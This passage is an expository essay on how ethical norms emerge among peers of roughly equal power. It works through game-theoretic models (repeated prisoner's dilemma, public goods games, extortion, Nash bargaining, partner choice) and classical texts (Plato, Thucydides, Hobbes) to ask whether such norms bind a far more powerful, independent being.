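# How Ethical Norms Emerge Among Interdependent Peers, and Whether They Extend to Beings of Unequal Power

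## The argument and the ideas it uses

According to some theories in philosophy, biology and psychology, ethical norms arise among peers because peers need each other's help and none of them can safely take it by force. Peers are agents with roughly equal power to help, harm and resist one another. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and blame one another for breaking.

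In the simplest case, neither of two foragers can bring down large game alone or live for long on what one person gathers. If one hides meat, the other can do the same, fight, or look for a better partner. Need and fear therefore give each a selfish reason to share fairly. The psychologist Michael Tomasello traces the origins of human morality to roughly this kind of joint foraging. If a third being could feed itself without help and take the foragers' meat whenever it liked, and neither forager could hurt it, need and fear would give it no reason to treat them well. It might still do so out of kindness or principle, or because it has no use for meat.

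Written out in steps, the reasoning about the two foragers runs as follows.

1. Agents gain by cooperating. Together they produce a cooperative surplus, something beyond what they would have apart.
2. No agent is strong enough to dominate the rest.
3. The same agents meet again and again.
4. Each can retaliate against a partner who cheats, or leave.
5. So each does better over time by refraining from force and fraud, provided the others refrain too.
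6. Agents who live this way also profit from knowing what the others want, believe and intend, since they have to choose partners and see betrayals coming. The same conditions therefore reward an understanding of other minds.

Steps 1 to 4 are supposed to be sufficient for mutual restraint among agents who look after their own interests with some foresight, but that does not make them necessary. Most of these conditions fail for the third being, so it lacks this particular reason for restraint. To conclude that it will not restrain itself, one must also assume that it has no other reason to, and much of the disagreement about unequal power is about that assumption.

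A norm also requires more than restraint. Two rivals who leave each other alone out of fear show restraint, but they have a norm only once each would blame the other for attacking and would expect bystanders to blame the attacker too.

### Power, dependence and ability

The third being has more power than the foragers, where power is the capacity to make others worse off and to resist their attempts to do the same. It is also less dependent, meaning it would lose less without the others' cooperation. It may also have more ability, meaning skill at reasoning, planning and acting.

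A person can have independence, power or ability without having the others. An infant depends on its parents for everything and has almost no power or ability. A rich hermit with plenty of stored food depends on nobody for now, but he may be no cleverer than the villagers nearby, and he could not keep them out if they acted together. A prisoner may be cleverer than every guard and still rely on them for food.

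In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things B can provide, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere. Someone building a house depends more on a lender if he badly wants the house, and less if there are many other lenders. Emerson then set A's power over B equal to B's dependence on A. Power therefore belongs to a relation, not a person, and "X has power" is an empty remark unless we say over whom. The third being has far more power than the two foragers when dealing with them, but might have only ordinary power among others of its kind.

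Emerson's equation combines power and dependence, which need to be kept separate here. He stretched "dependence" to cover most if not all forms of power, which would presumably make a robbery victim dependent on the robber for not getting hurt. Separate terms let us describe a being that could hurt the foragers and has nothing they want, or a trader whom they badly need and could easily rob. Social psychologists draw a similar line. In the definitions that *Cultures and Persons* reproduces, mutual dependence is the degree to which each person's outcomes depend on how each behaves, while power is the degree to which one person determines everyone's outcomes and the others do not influence his. The two foragers rate high on mutual dependence, and the third being rates high on power. People also make this distinction in everyday life. *Fostering Attachment Security* (2020) lists power and mutual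 dependence among five separate features by which people perceive their everyday interactions.

Biologists can express one agent's interest in another's welfare as a number, which *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* (2024) calls the actor's stake, *s*, in the recipient. Helping benefits the actor overall only if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by *s*, is greater than what the actor gives up. Suppose a forager gives up one meal to bring a sick partner three. The forager gains overall if *s* is above one third, meaning that each meal the partner eats is eventually worth more than a third of a meal to the forager. A being with no stake in the foragers gains nothing in this way from helping them, however little it gives up.

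Dependence affects whether an agent benefits from cooperating, and power affects whether others can check or punish it. Ability doesn't directly affect either. A clever forager who still needs a partner, and whom the partner could still hurt, has the same reasons to be fair as a less clever one, at least until the clever forager uses that ability to make weapons, store food or build walls.

### Origin, compliance and entitlement

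People who argue about this account often confuse claims about how norms arose, why an agent complies with them, and who owes what to whom. For example, a fishing village may have a rule against stealing from another family's nets because the first families feared each other's revenge. A woman living there now may follow the rule without thinking of revenge, because she would be ashamed to break it. Neither the rule's history nor her motives settle whether the villagers owe the same restraint to a shipwrecked stranger who has no nets and no relatives to avenge him.

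Evidence for one of these claims is therefore weak evidence for the others. Even if an archaeologist showed that sharing rules began among equals, a powerful person could still obey them today out of habit or conviction. Justice as mutual advantage, as philosophers call it, is a claim about who owes what to whom. It holds that the rules of justice are those from which every party gains. On this view, it is hard to see what anyone owes to the vulnerable, meaning those who can neither add to the cooperative surplus nor threaten others. The best-known test of the view is David Hume's imagined creatures, who are too weak to make their resentment felt. Someone could reject the view and still accept that norms arose among peers.

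### Two games and what repetition does to them

The step from the four conditions to mutual restraint is a piece of game theory. It uses two small games.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two bank robbers held by police in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". For the foragers, cooperating is sharing the day's food and defecting is hiding it.

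The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau in which hunters must all keep to their posts to catch a deer, and one of them sees a hare run past. In this game, nobody gains by letting down a faithful partner, but a hunter who keeps his post while his partner chases hares goes home with nothing.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms connected the two games. The numbers below are from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) and give the payoff to one player, "you".

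| You | The other | Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Same game, 0.6 chance of another round each time | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperates | 3 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Defects | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperates | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Defect | Defects | 2 | 5 | 3 |

In the one-shot dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 4 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates and 2 rather than 1 if the partner defects. Skyrms allowed only two strategies in the repeated game. A player either always defects or follows Trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and never again after that. With a 0.6 chance of another round, the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average, so two Trigger players, scoring 3 a round, expect 7.5 points each. A player who always defects against Trigger gets 4 points in the first round and 2 a round for the remaining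 1.5 rounds on average, for an expected total of 7, half a point less than by cooperating. If the chance of another round falls below one half, defecting scores more.

The 0.6 can also stand for a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next round compared with this one. The calculation is the same whether the foragers may never meet again or value later rounds less.

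Repetition does not make cooperation certain. If both players always defect, each gets 5, and a player who switches to Trigger alone gets only 4, so mutual defection is stable, just as mutual cooperation is. Skyrms concluded that the prospect of future dealings turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where the players' problem is trust. With these payoffs, a player should choose Trigger only if the chance that the other has also chosen it is above two thirds. In the stag hunt itself, the threshold is three quarters.

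Skyrms found the same structure in Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, who pull together by convention though neither has promised the other anything. A convention is a rule each party prefers to follow as long as the others do, though another rule could also have worked, as a slower stroke would have for the rowers. A convention doesn't require blame, and something more must be added to make it a norm, such as a rower's resentment when his partner stops rowing.

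The foragers' other protection is that they can leave a partner. An agent's outside option is what it gets by leaving its current partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma with a third move, staying out, which gives both players a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If that payoff is 2.5 in the one-shot game above, a sensible player takes part only if she expects the other to cooperate, so a known cheat ends up without partners.

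If one player's outside option is worth more than 3, she has no reason to take part honestly, because she does better alone than in the best honest partnership. If it is worth more than 4, she does better alone than she would even by cheating, so she walks away and the other player loses only a partner. Independence by itself therefore leads to indifference. The third being is dangerous because it can take the meat whether or not the foragers agree to deal with it. The optional game has no such move, because either player can always stay out and so stop the other from profiting.

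### Glaucon, Melos and Hobbes

An early version of the argument appears in the second book of Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon presents a case he says he does not believe because he wants to hear Socrates answer it properly. According to this case, doing wrong is naturally good and suffering it is naturally bad, but the harm of suffering wrong outweighs the benefit of doing it. People who lack the power to do wrong and avoid suffering it therefore agree among themselves to do neither, and they call the terms of their agreement justice. In this account, a real man with the power to do wrong "would be mad" to join such an agreement.

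Glaucon treats the origin of justice and the reasons people comply with it as separate topics. To explain compliance, he tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man with the same ring would do the same. The ring gives its wearer less than the third being's strength would, because it frees him from retaliation but leaves him as dependent on others as before, since a king still needs subjects. Glaucon is also predicting how people would behave, and he supports this prediction mostly with what he takes every man to believe.

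In *The Melian Dialogue*, Thucydides sets the argument in a real war. Athens sent thirty-eight ships against Melos, a Spartan colony, in 416 BC. The Athenian envoys refuse to discuss whether they have any right to be there. In one translation, they tell the Melians that among practical people "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel". That could mean that the strong owe the weak nothing, or only that it is useless for the weak to bring up justice.

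The rest of the exchange in *The Peloponnesian War* is less one-sided than the famous line. The Athenians refuse to discuss what is right, so the Melians appeal to Athens's own interest. They argue that anyone in danger needs to be able to appeal to what is fair, and that Athens will need this too if its empire falls. They add that an attack would make enemies of every neutral city. The Athenian envoys reply that they worry less about a rival power than about revolt by their own subjects, who would take a neutral Melos as a sign of weakness. Reputation helps to keep peers honest with each other, but here it gives Athens a reason to crush the weaker party, because Athens is concerned with how it looks to subjects it rules by fear. The Melians refused to submit, and the Athenians built a wall around the town.

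Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), explained why human beings meet the condition that nobody can dominate the rest. Some people are stronger or quicker, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. This argument rests on a definition in his *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen*, which says that equals are those who can do equal things against each other, and that killing is the greatest of those things. Equality in this sense is closer to a shared vulnerability than to equal talent.

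Hobbes thought equality leads to conflict, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to derive norms from equality alone. People of equal ability have equal hopes, so they compete for the same things, distrust each other, and find it safest to strike first. But equality also stops anyone from winning for good, which gives everyone a reason to want a way out. Hobbes's solution is for each person to give up the right to take whatever he likes, if the others will do the same. Someone who gives it up alone leaves himself open to attack, and so loses by cooperating, like the hunter in a stag hunt who stays at his post while the rest chase hares. Hobbes thought people would not keep such an agreement unless they feared the consequences of breaking it, so he wanted a sovereign to punish those who did.

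Hobbes also considered the third being, in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*. He writes that people set up a sovereign by agreement only because none of them could rule the others by force. A man of "power irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule by that power. Hobbes applies this to God. He derives God's right to rule and afflict human beings from omnipotence, and explicitly not from God's having made them or been good to them. Such a being breaks no agreement, because it never had a reason to enter one. Hobbes does speak of the irresistible man defending the others as well as ruling them, but "according to his own discretion", and in this passage he offers no reason for the man to defend them if he chooses not to.

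## Repeated dealings and the power to retaliate

Unlike Hobbes's man of irresistible power, most real parties lose something when the people around them stop cooperating. A landlord loses rent if the tenants leave, and an empire loses tribute if its subjects stop paying. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, we can calculate how large this loss must be for the threat of it to keep the stronger party cooperating.

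### The retaliation threshold

Let T be a player's payoff from cheating a partner who cooperates, R the payoff when both cooperate, and P the payoff when both defect. Suppose both players follow Trigger, so that one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, and let δ be the discount factor. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

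R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The most common payoffs in the literature are T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, with 0 for a cooperator whose partner cheats. The threshold is then 2/4, or 0.5, the same as with Skyrms's payoffs. If δ is the chance of another round, a relationship that lasts two rounds on average just meets this threshold.

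If one party becomes able to do almost as well alone, so that its P rises to 2.8 while everything else stays the same, its threshold rises to 2/2.2, or about 0.91, which corresponds to a relationship of eleven rounds on average. At P = 3 the threshold is 1, which no discount factor reaches, and above 3 the stronger party prefers no cooperation to honest cooperation. The weaker party's payoffs have not changed, so its threshold is still 0.5. At discount factors between 0.5 and 0.91, the threat of retaliation therefore deters only the weaker party from cheating.

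The formula is easier to interpret if we split T − P into two parts. The temptation, T − R, is what a player gains by cheating once. The player's dependence, R − P, is what it loses in each later round without the other's cooperation. The threshold is the temptation divided by the sum of temptation and dependence. As dependence approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1 for any temptation greater than zero.

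Cooperation can survive low dependence if the temptation to cheat is also low. If the strong party could get only 3.1 by cheating, because it had little use for the foragers' meat, its threshold with P = 2.8 would be 0.1/0.3, or one third. The weaker party's power to retaliate also matters, because it may be able to do more than withdraw its help. If it could burn stores worth one point a round, the strong party's P would fall from 2.8 to 1.8, and the threshold from 0.91 to about 0.63.

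*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) proves that Trigger, which the paper calls Grim, can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium whenever any strategies can, in a broad class of games where players contribute to a common pot. So although Trigger is harsh, no subtler strategy in these games can secure full cooperation from a partner when Trigger cannot.

The weaker party can also keep a strong partner by giving up some of its own gains. Suppose it hands over one point in each round of mutual cooperation, so that the strong party gets 4 and the weaker party 2. With P at 2.8, the strong party's threshold falls from 0.91 to about 0.45. The weaker party's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because it now gains less from cooperating. These unequal terms can therefore sustain full cooperation at a discount factor of 0.75, whereas equal terms require 0.91.

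### Public goods games among unequals

In the public goods game that Hauser and colleagues studied, each player receives an endowment of tokens every round and chooses how many to put in a common pot. Each contribution grows by a factor of *r*, the contributor's productivity, and the players split the pot equally. With two players and a productivity of 1.6, each token contributed returns 0.8 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 of a token and the partner gains 0.8.

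For full cooperation between two players, the threshold for player 1 is

δ ≥ (2 − r₁)e₁ / (r₂e₂),

where *e* is a player's endowment. The top line is proportional to what player 1 saves by withholding everything, and the bottom line to what player 1 loses when player 2 stops contributing. The same condition with the labels swapped applies to player 2, and cooperation needs a discount factor that satisfies both.

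To test the theory, Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online and put them in pairs, 203 of which finished the game. Every pair played at least 20 rounds, and from then on each round had a one-half chance of leading to another. Both players knew each other's endowment and productivity. The table gives the formula's threshold for each of the five treatments, along with what people did. "Surplus" is how far the pair's total payoff exceeded its endowments.

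| Treatment | Pairs | Endowments | Productivities | Threshold for δ | Share contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 42 | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 42 | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivities | 40 | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned (richer player more productive) | 39 | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
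| Misaligned (richer player less productive) | 40 | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | above 1 | 45.5% | 23.1% |

After round 20, the discount factor was effectively 0.5. This was above the threshold in the three treatments where people contributed nearly three quarters of their tokens, and below it in the two where they contributed less than half. Five treatments are too few to show that people were responding to the threshold. They may, for instance, have contributed less because they disagreed about what a fair contribution was when one of them was richer.

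The misaligned treatment is a laboratory version of the case where P exceeds R. The rich, unproductive player gets 72.5 tokens a round if both players contribute everything and 75 if neither contributes anything, so the partner cannot secure full cooperation by threatening to stop contributing. These rich players gave 39.7% of their endowment, while their poorer partners gave 62.9%. In about an eighth of rounds, both players contributed 25 tokens, which was all of the poor player's endowment and a third of the rich player's. By the same arithmetic as before, a discount factor of about 0.37 can sustain that arrangement, so the players could enforce equal contributions in tokens but not equal shares of their endowments.

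Inequality helped when the richer player was also the more productive one. The productive player loses only 0.05 of a token on each one contributed, while the less productive player loses more and so is more tempted to withhold. Giving the less productive player fewer tokens leaves that player less to withhold and gives the productive partner more to withdraw in return. Total output also rises, because more tokens are multiplied by 1.9 and fewer by 1.3. For these productivities, the formula implies that cooperation is easiest to sustain when the productive player has about 69% of the tokens. Above about 93%, no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation, because the poorer player has too little left to withdraw.

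Players in this game could not seize each other's tokens, and the pot was always split equally. The experiment therefore tests how well people can restrain each other by withholding help, not by using force.

Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, extended the theory to groups of any size and separated two goals a group might have. It could choose the endowments that sustain cooperation at the lowest discount factor, or the ones that produce the most while full cooperation remains an equilibrium. Both goals favour giving more to more productive players, but the second always calls for more inequality. For two players with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, the first goal gives the more productive player 69% of the tokens and the second gives 92%. At 92%, that player is indifferent between cooperating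 and cheating, so full cooperation would end if that player depended any less on the other.

The least productive player can fare badly under the second goal. Hübner and colleagues simulated players with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1 who learn by trial and error, and the group earned most when the third player received no endowment at all. That player still collects a third of the pot, but only because the rules of the game guarantee it, since the player has no contribution to threaten to withhold. Larger groups can favor more equal endowments. When three highly unequal players are duplicated to make a group of six, the most resilient distribution shifts from almost everything for one player to nearly equal shares. This is because each player gets back a smaller part of their own contribution, which makes the temptation to withhold more similar for everyone.

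Experiments with larger groups suggest that inequality reduces cooperation mainly among the rich. *Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025) pooled individual decisions from 24 published public goods experiments, with 7,650 participants in groups of three or more. On average, poor participants gave about the same share of their endowment as people in equal groups did, and rich participants gave a smaller share. As inequality grew, the share given by the rich fell further, while the share given by the poor did not change significantly. This counts against the idea that people contribute mainly to even out payoffs, since the rich should then give a larger share. The pattern was absent in the first round, so it probably depends on how people respond to each other during play.

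People may also agree on a fair rule and fail to follow it. Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, had 558 people play in pairs for a reward that both received if their joint contributions reached a target. Pairs could reach it by each giving half. About 90% of pairs did so when the players were equal or differed only in productivity, and fewer did when their endowments differed. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants most often called equal shares fair, but only about a quarter of the pairs with unequal endowments kept to that rule. The richer players typically gave more tokens but a smaller share of their endowment.

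### Extortion

Retaliation can also serve a player who wants more than an equal share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player fix a relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. A player using an extortionate strategy ensures that her gain above P, the payoff for mutual defection, is always a chosen multiple of her partner's.

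Their example uses the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a multiple of 3. The extortioner bases each move only on the previous round. She cooperates with probability 11/13 if both cooperated, 1/2 if only she did, 7/26 if only her partner did, and never if both defected. Against a partner who always cooperates, she cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven on average. She averages 3.73 points per round and he averages 1.91. This is the best he can do against her, so he should always cooperate if he cares only about his own score and she never changes her strategy.

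The two players face the same payoffs, so a player can extort without any advantage in power or dependence, but she must be committed to her strategy. If her partner thinks she might change it, then, as Press and Dyson pointed out, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can refuse it, leaving both worse off. Her partner may refuse in the hope that she will ask for less.

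Refusing can lower her score more than it lowers his. If he plays win-stay, lose-shift, repeating moves that scored well and changing those that scored badly, he gets about 1.45 points a round in the long run. She gets 2.36, well short of the 3 she would get from steady mutual cooperation. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) identified classes of such "unbending" strategies. An extortioner who wants the highest score against them should offer an equal split. These strategies are less of a threat to an extortioner who depends less on her partner. If her P were 2.8, she could guarantee herself at least 2.8 a round by always defecting, whatever he did.

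People often refuse to cooperate fully with an extortioner, even when refusing lowers their own earnings. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous partners, because people withheld full cooperation from them. A later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found the opposite when play went on long enough and people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. This fits Press and Dyson's analysis, since there is little point in holding out against a program that cannot be persuaded to change its strategy.

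Extortion also tends to fail in an evolving population. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that extortionate strategies are not evolutionarily stable on their own. Extortioners who can recognise an opponent's strategy gain only a short-lived advantage, because opposing strategies evolve to counteract the recognition. Extortioners also do badly against each other, because they fall into mutual defection and each get the payoff P.

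These results mostly concern players with equal options. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) gave one player in each group of students an advantage. This "double player" played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners. In one version, the double player could also replace one of the partners every ten rounds with a third person, who earned nothing while waiting. Double players counted as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made it worthwhile for the partners to cooperate. Thirteen of the 29 double players who could replace a partner met this definition, compared with 1 of the 17 who could not.

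The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1 cents. In the groups with a replacement option but no extortioner, both sides earned 22.1 cents. The double players chose how to behave, so the extortioners may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the gap does not reliably measure how much extortion raises earnings. Steady mutual cooperation would have earned everyone 30 cents per interaction, more than the extortioners made. 16 of the 29 double players with the replacement option did not use it to extort.

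The option to end the relationship helps whoever holds it. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, analysed a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs in which the partner can leave after any round. He proved that no strategy can then guarantee an extortionate relation between the two players' total payoffs, or any other fixed linear relation between those totals alone. An extortioner balances rounds that favour her against rounds that favour her partner, who can leave before the totals reach the relation she planned. The theorem rules out only guaranteed extortion, so a partner with no better alternative may still stay and be extorted.

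In some experiments, one side can punish and the other cannot retaliate. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an earlier experiment in which one player could demand money from another in each round and punish a refusal. If everyone cared only about money, the player making demands would never punish, and the other would always refuse. In practice, players who made demands punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of the players who faced demands complied.

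### Bargaining from unequal positions

A weaker party who offers something in return for cooperation has to agree with the other party on how much. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1950. Two parties can divide something if they agree, and each gets a fallback, or "disagreement point", if they do not. Nash listed a few conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet and derived a single answer from them, which is that the parties should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks.

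Suppose two foragers can bring in ten kilos of meat together and one kilo each alone. The product of their gains is largest when each takes five kilos, for a gain of four apiece. Now suppose the stronger forager could get six kilos alone. The fallbacks then total seven kilos, leaving a surplus of three from working together. Nash's solution splits that surplus equally, so the stronger forager takes 7.5 kilos and the weaker one 2.5, and each gains 1.5 by agreeing. The stronger forager would no longer accept an equal split of the meat, because five kilos is less than the six available alone.

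Nash later reinterpreted the fallback as the result of a threat. LaCroix and O'Connor (2022) explain in *Power by Association* that a bargainer with a more credible threat can lower the opponent's fallback and profit from it. If the stronger forager could also keep the weaker one from hunting alone, the weaker one's fallback would drop to zero and the division would become eight kilos to two. The weaker forager loses 2.5 kilos because the stronger one has become less dependent, and another half kilo because the stronger one can also do harm. If the stronger forager made no threat but could get nine kilos alone, there would be no surplus to divide. If it could get more than nine, no division would be better for both than working apart.

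In laboratories, people tend to use a strong position less than this theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn their fallbacks and found that they under-responded to their bargaining position, which the study examined in connection with the norm of 50–50 splits. In *An Experimental Analysis of Asymmetric Power in Conflict Bargaining*, where disagreement led to a fight with a random winner, participants with better odds of winning demanded more, but the increase was again smaller than the theory predicts. A preference for equal division may reduce inequality, but it does not guarantee peace. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that when the parties chose their own demands, conflict was more likely when their fighting strengths were more unequal.

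### Unfair conventions between groups

Most people follow a convention about who gets what instead of negotiating each division afresh, and several philosophers have modelled how such conventions arise. In the usual model, two people each demand a low, medium or high share of ten units, say 4, 5 or 6. Each gets what they demanded if the demands total ten or less, and a fallback amount if they total more. People meet at random and gradually adopt whatever demands have worked well.

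Within a single group, the equal split usually wins. O'Connor (2025) works through a population in which 20% demand 4, 50% demand 5 and 30% demand 6, with fallbacks of zero. Those who demand 4 always get it. Those who demand 5 average 3.5, and those who demand 6 average 1.2, because they succeed only against people who demand 4. The high demand therefore dies out, and demanding 5 then yields more than demanding 4. LSE's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* describes a further drawback of unequal demands within one group. Two people who demand 6 get only their fallbacks, and two who demand 4 waste part of the resource.

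If the population consists of two recognisable groups, this drawback disappears. Everyone in group A can demand 6 from members of group B, who demand 4 in return, and no one clashes. Nobody can gain by deviating alone. A member of B who asked for 5 would get only the fallback. The arrangement is therefore a stable convention, though it is worse for group B.

Either group could end up with the larger share, but their fallbacks affect which one is more likely to. *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (Bruner and O'Connor, 2016) models academic partnerships in which one side has a higher baseline of success, less to lose if the collaboration fails, or better rewards for working alone. It finds that the less powerful partner can be disadvantaged in each case. According to LaCroix and O'Connor's summary of the result, when every member of one group has a better fallback, the population is more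 likely to arrive at a convention in which that group demands the high share.

This happens without anyone making a threat, as a small calculation shows. Suppose some members of the other group demand 4 and the rest demand 5. Demanding 5 always yields 5, while demanding 6 yields 6 from those who demand 4 and the fallback from the rest. With a fallback of zero, demanding 6 is better on average only if more than five sixths of the other group demand 4. With a fallback of 3, the threshold is two thirds. The group with the higher fallback therefore starts making high demands sooner, and the other group learns from those demands that asking for 4 is the safe choice. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1993 that a related learning process settles in the long run on Nash's bargaining solution.

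An unfair convention can form even when neither group has more power, either by chance or because the groups differ in size. In other models by Bruner and O'Connor, a minority can be disadvantaged simply because it is small. Its members meet the majority far more often than the majority meets them, so they adapt faster and often learn to ask for less.

All of these models produce conventions in the sense introduced earlier, and LaCroix and O'Connor accept that the models are probably too simple to capture norms. No one in the models blames anyone else. A member of the weaker group demands 4 because demanding 5 has gone badly, and would demand 4 whether or not anyone thought the higher demand was wrong. Explaining a norm would require showing why members of both groups come to condemn a person who asks for more than the customary share.

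LaCroix and O'Connor also dropped the assumption that everyone in a group is equally powerful, and gave a few members of one group, or even just one, a better fallback than everyone else. A single powerful member made the whole group more likely to end up with the high demand, because people in the other group generalised from their dealings with that member to the rest. But some individuals with good fallbacks got the low share because the convention had already gone against their group. They compare this with housework. Bargaining theory predicts that a woman who earns as much as her husband will do no more of it than he does, but women who earn as much or more still tend to do most of it.

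## Leaving a bad partner and combining against a strong one

In most models of unfair conventions, people meet at random and have to deal with whomever they meet. A weak forager would do better if she could turn down a greedy hunter and look for another, or if she could call on three friends when he tried to take her meat. Both options would limit what he could gain by being stronger, even though she would still be the weaker fighter.

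### Competing to be chosen

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that the human sense of fairness evolved because our ancestors could choose whom to work with. A hunter who kept too much of the catch lost partners to more generous rivals, while one who gave away too much kept his partners but ate less than he could have. *Free to choose* summarises the theory as saying that natural selection worked against both making and accepting exploitative offers. The theory also traces certain forms of punishment and helping to this freedom to change partners. It explains how the sense of fairness evolved and does not describe what people have in mind when they share.

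Unequal partners pose a difficulty for the theory. If a strong hunter can get his way with everyone he meets, changing partners seems to do little for the weak, who would only end up with another bully. In *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, Debove, Baumard and André (2015) built a model to test whether equal sharing could evolve anyway.

### How the strong could come to share equally

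The model uses a version of the ultimatum game in which two individuals divide a benefit of cooperation. If the proposer and responder could never meet anyone else, the responder would gain by accepting any offer, so the proposer could keep nearly everything. The model gives this advantage to the stronger individual, who always proposes in the most extreme version.

Individuals are born strong or weak at random. They start out alone and meet others at a fixed rate. When two meet, one makes the other an offer. If the other accepts, the pair leave the pool of available partners until their interaction ends. If the other refuses, both return to the pool with nothing. Individuals inherit how much they offer to strong and weak partners and the least they will accept from each, with occasional mutations. Those who accumulate more benefits leave more offspring.

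Debove and colleagues started their simulations with strong individuals who offered the weak nothing. Over thousands of generations, offers to the weak rose to nearly half the benefit when finding a new partner was quick compared with the length of an interaction, but stayed very low when it was slow. Near-equal sharing still evolved when only 5% of the population was weak, and in populations as small as 50.

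A short calculation explains the result. Debove and colleagues also analysed a simplified version in which an individual who refuses an offer can expect δ times its average payoff from the next interaction. Let the benefit be 1, let *x* be the fraction of the population that is weak, and let *G* be a weak individual's average payoff. A weak individual should refuse any offer below δ*G*, and a strong proposer has no reason to offer more than that. When two weak individuals meet, each is equally likely to propose, so each gets one half on average. Therefore

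*G* = *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)δ*G*,

and the offer from strong to weak is

δ*G* = δ*x* / (2(1 − δ(1 − *x*))).

| Discount factor δ | Offer if half the population is weak | Offer if 5% is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

As δ approaches 1, the offer approaches one half, as long as some individuals are weak, however few. A weak individual then loses almost nothing by waiting, so she can refuse every stingy offer until she meets another weak individual. Strong individuals who want to work with her must match what she would get from that partner. Debove and colleagues conclude that strength gives an advantage only within a single encounter, while bargaining power depends on opportunities in the population as a whole.

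### What the result depends on

In this model, strength only determines who makes the offer. If the strong could stop the weak from working with each other, the term *x*/2 would disappear from the equation, *G* would fall to zero, and so would the offer. Debove and colleagues accept that fairness could not evolve if the strong could force others to interact with them. They reply that someone who spends the day watching whom his partners meet has little time left to hunt. This is a good reply for a lone forager, but a weaker one for a landlord with hired guards, or for anyone else who can watch many people with little effort.

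Equal sharing also requires the weak to be productive without the strong. In the model, two weak individuals produce as much together as a mixed pair does. If they produced only 0.4, the same calculation would give a weak individual an offer of about 0.2 when waiting carries no penalty. Debove and colleagues suggest that this is one reason equal sharing is rare among other animals, where a strong partner usually brings protection, territory or food that two weak ones could not get. Humans have more ways to be useful to each other, many of which don't depend on physical strength.

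In the model, strong individuals also need partners, because nobody earns anything alone. If a strong individual could earn 0.7 without a partner, it would refuse an equal split and work alone, like the player with a good outside option in the optional prisoner's dilemma.

Finally, there must be enough opportunities to choose between. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, simulated 100 individuals who moved between patches of food that were best exploited in pairs. Cooperation evolved only when there were at least 50 patches. With fewer, every patch was already crowded, so another partner was a nuisance and nobody gained by attracting one. Adding potential partners made things worse when patches were scarce. Ecoffet and colleagues think human intelligence helped cooperation evolve by letting people find food in more places. If so, ability can protect the weak indirectly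 by giving them more places to go.

### Equal options and unequal contributions

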